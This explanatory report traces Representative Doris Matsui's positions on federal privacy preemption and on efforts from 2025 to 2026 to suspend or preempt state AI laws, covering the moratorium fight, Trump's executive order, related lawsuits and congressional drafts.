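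The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the privacy bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022. Matsui voted yes, according to the committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022). Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats, cast the two votes against.

Matsui's support for the bill was conditional because it would have preempted much of California's privacy law. "Without additional changes, it will not have my support on the floor," she said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. She explained that she was voting yes only to continue the discussion.

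The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022) lists 12 amendments to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, none of them from Matsui. One, from Eshoo, would have let every state pass stronger protections than the federal ones. Matsui spoke in support of the idea and said that California needed to be able to "continue to raise the bar on privacy", according to IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*.

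## State AI laws and Matsui's statements on AI

The 2022 privacy bill would at least have replaced California's rules with federal ones. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed suspending state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. Much of Matsui's work on AI since then has been opposing that idea.

### The moratorium clause

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, put the moratorium into the committee's part of that year's budget reconciliation bill. Under the text quoted in Hendrix (2025), *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had no effect until the ten years ended.

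The clause exempted laws that mainly made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. California could still have used its ordinary fraud law against a company that cheated customers with a chatbot. Republicans later added an exception for laws with criminal penalties.

The moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing laws that make AI developers disclose their training data, make clinics tell patients when a message is AI-generated, and give performers rights over digital copies of themselves. It would also have applied to SB 53, the state's law on the largest AI developers, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September.

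At the committee's markup, Matsui called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers" and pointed to California laws against harms that federal law does not clearly protect against. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, replied that nobody wanted AI to go unregulated, but that Congress should write the rules and "needs to get its act together". He did not expect the moratorium to run its full term, saying that "no one wants this to go on for ten years".

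But the clause had no provision to end the ban early or make it depend on Congress passing legislation. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told a subcommittee a week later that the ban would give Congress another reason to delay acting. She cited the failure of the committee's own privacy legislation, according to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

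Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed such a pause in 2024. He argued that consumer protection, civil rights and product defect laws would still apply to AI. That argument is reasonable for an AI system that discriminates against job applicants, but weak for the disclosure of training data, which no general law requires.

The committee voted down an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the House passed the bill on May 22.

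### Two letters to the Senate

On June 5, Matsui led a letter from California Democrats to the Senate's party leaders and the two senior members of its Commerce Committee. Rep. Doris Matsui's office (2025) published the text in *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. Besides the general case for state laws, the members made several specific objections:

- The term "automated decision systems" was so broad that it arguably covered any computer processing.
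- States could not have set special conditions for the AI they bought themselves, such as software for public schools.
- The exception for criminal penalties would have encouraged states to make crimes of things that a fine or a civil suit could deal with better.
- State laws had shown Congress what works. The members gave the example of the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images shared without consent, which came after years of state laws on the subject.

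The California members also argued that the moratorium did not belong in a reconciliation bill. House Republicans had tied it to $500 million for the Commerce Department's computer systems, arguing that conflicting state laws would make it harder for the government to buy AI. The California members replied that states cannot regulate federal purchases, so the moratorium had no effect on the budget.

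Senate Republicans then tied the provision more closely to the budget by making money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet networks, conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce its AI laws. On June 12, Matsui and three other Democrats, April McClain Delaney, Greg Landsman and Troy Carter, led a second letter, which urged Senate leaders to strike the provision (Rep. Doris Matsui's office, *Matsui, McClain Delaney, Landsman, Carter Urge Senate Leadership to Strike Provision*, 2025). They wrote that the program had already committed all $42.45 billion to states and territories, and that the condition would let the administration take the money back from states that kept their AI laws. Rural households, they argued, would lose internet service over a policy unrelated to broadband.

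The members also called the new version a plain violation of the Senate's reconciliation rules. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on those rules, disagreed and let a version of it stay in the bill.

On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) attributed the moratorium's defeat partly to fears for a Tennessee law that protects country musicians and for state laws against child sexual abuse material.

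Matsui's office says she "led opposition" to the moratorium. She led both letters, but Democrats held only 47 Senate seats, so at least four Republicans had to join them. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, and they probably had more influence on Republican senators than House Democrats did.

### The attempt to revive it

In November 2025, Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill. Matsui and five other Democrats led a letter against it on November 26, which 81 House members signed, all Democrats. They complained that the sponsors were avoiding a public debate by using a bill that Congress has to pass (Rep. Doris Matsui's office, 2025). They also cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

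The letter went to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the ban would not be in the defense bill. Some Republicans had also opposed the ban, so the letter's effect is unclear.

### Trump's executive order

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds for AI. Matsui and seven other Democrats in the AI Caucus responded in a joint statement the next day, according to her office.

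President Trump went further on December 11 with an executive order (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for interfering with interstate commerce. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. He also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt such laws under their existing powers.

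A state has to pay to defend its law in court even if it wins. The possible loss of broadband money also puts pressure on states, without any court ruling. A state with a law on the Commerce Department's list would lose its "non-deployment" BEAD funds, the part of its grant not needed for building networks. These funds total an estimated $21 billion nationally, according to *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026).

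California's BEAD allocation is about $1.8 billion. The Markup reported that by the time Trump signed the order, the state had committed much of that to projects that would connect more than 300,000 people. The BEAD condition does not apply to this construction money, so California could lose only the remainder. But Trump also told every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its other discretionary grants, and the order does not limit how much money that could involve.

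In her office's *Matsui Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), Matsui called the order "illegal federal coercion, plain and simple" and a gift to big technology companies. Her legal claim is strongest on the broadband money. Courts expect Congress to spell out the conditions on grants to states, and McGrail points out that the BEAD statute never mentions AI. Even the order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Her claim is weaker on the lawsuits, because the Justice Department may ask a court to strike down a state law it considers unconstitutional.

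The White House removed the leaked draft's paragraph attacking California's SB 53, Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*. This change helped California. The final order names only one state law, a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination.

### The GUARDRAILS Act

Matsui is one of four co-leads of the bill to repeal the order. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on March 20, 2026, as H.R. 8031. The *GUARDRAILS Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides in a single sentence that the order "shall have no force or effect" and that no federal money may be used to carry it out. All 33 cosponsors at its introduction, including Matsui, were Democrats. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a Senate version, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

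The bill would end the order's task force and its condition on BEAD money. It would not stop Congress from preempting state laws later or companies from challenging them in court. It has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president, because he could veto it. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees.

### The first court cases

The Justice Department's task force began work in January 2026. In April, the department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law. The department argued that a state violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection when it makes companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex. The argument also bears on Matsui's algorithm bill, which would make platforms justify such differences.

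Colorado repealed the law before a court could settle the question. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the administration was still citing the law in a new proposal. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Governor Jared Polis had supported a pause in state AI laws since 2025, although he preferred a pause lasting two to four years.

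States have done better in two other cases, which xAI brought without relying on the order:

- **California's training data law.** The company sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused to block it, and xAI appealed, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.
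- **Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people.** A federal judge refused to block this law on September 4, 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

Both rulings let the states enforce their laws while the cases continue, but neither is final. The Minnesota judge's reasons also have little bearing on whether such a law violates the First Amendment. And neither case tests the broadband condition, the part of the order that Matsui had the best grounds to call illegal.

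### New preemption bills

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national AI standard that would preempt most state rules, with exceptions for laws that protect children and consumers. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan had signed Matsui's November letter against the moratorium.

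For three years, their draft would stop states from regulating how companies build AI systems, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, federal law would require developers with the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report what they had tested before each release, and hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

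The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful actions by an AI system without human oversight. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same definition. The similarity supports Matsui's argument that Congress can learn from the states, though the draft would displace much of SB 53.

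Members of both parties opposed the draft. Three Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI rejected it the same day, and the AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed its preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Guthrie's committee for a bill.

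In July, a bipartisan group introduced the draft's audit and transparency rules for large developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the floor.

Matsui does not appear to have taken a public position on the Obernolte-Trahan draft or the FRONTIER Act. In 2025 she repeatedly objected that the Republicans' moratorium would suspend state laws with no "meaningful" federal protections in place, and she offered to work on "robust federal legislation". That objection applies less clearly to the draft, which contains federal protections, at least against the most severe risks. She has not specified what protections would be enough for her to accept limits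 on California's laws, although on privacy she wanted states to be free to exceed the federal standard.

She may soon have to, because the House Democrats' AI commission plans to write its own framework. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead the commission, promised in June that the framework would be ready by the end of 2026, for use if the party won the House.

### The benefits and harms of AI

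Matsui talks about AI mostly as a practical technology that depends on good networks. At a subcommittee hearing on June 4, 2025, she praised AI for improving GPS directions, extending phone battery life and preventing network outages. She also expected it to help defend networks against cyberattacks.

Most of her complaints that day were about access and investment. She said Trump was undermining American leadership in AI with tariffs, cuts to research and a freeze on BEAD money. She also criticized the cancellation of nearly $3 billion in grants for digital skills and equipment, including $70 million for California. She said people without a good internet connection would miss the benefits of AI.

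Her November letter is more specific about harms. It lists deepfakes, targeted scams, biased automated decisions and dangers to children online. It also cites reports of AI-induced psychosis and of suicides encouraged by chatbots, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents had sued OpenAI that August, and the chatbot's role in his death was still an allegation when the members wrote the letter.

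Her hearing statement, her 2025 letters and her response to the executive order do not mention catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI. She comes closest when she praises SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks, but the November letter describes it only as a law on transparency and safety. These documents are mainly about state powers and broadband, and she may have discussed the risks elsewhere, so the omission does not show that she dismisses them.

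### Do state laws burden small firms?

Supporters of preemption often argue on behalf of start-ups. A company with ten employees may not be able to pay lawyers to follow every state's AI laws, as Google can. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, warned at the May 2025 hearing that heavy rules might keep the next great American company from succeeding. This is a reasonable worry, since 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by MeriTalk. Even Trahan, who opposed the moratorium, agreed at the hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers.

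Matsui replies that clear rules help companies because people are more willing to use products they trust, but her letters offer no evidence that this gain outweighs the cost of compliance for a small company. Her better reply is that states can exempt small companies. She praised SB 53 for protecting the public without "overburdening smaller developers", and the law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

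But SB 53 is a convenient example. California's training data law, which she also defended, has no exemption for small developers, and other rules apply to anyone who sells or uses a certain kind of tool. Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants. Its customers in New York City need an annual independent bias audit, while those in California must keep records of automated decisions for four years. Neither duty is extreme, but the start-up has to build its product around both, and a third state could add a different requirement.

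This is a good argument for a common federal rule, perhaps with a small-business exemption like the one in Matsui's algorithm bill. It is a much weaker argument for the moratorium, which would have lifted the burden by leaving job applicants with only general laws to protect them. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would not help this start-up much, because states could still regulate how employers use its software. It would do more for a small company that trains its own models and must now comply with California's disclosure law.
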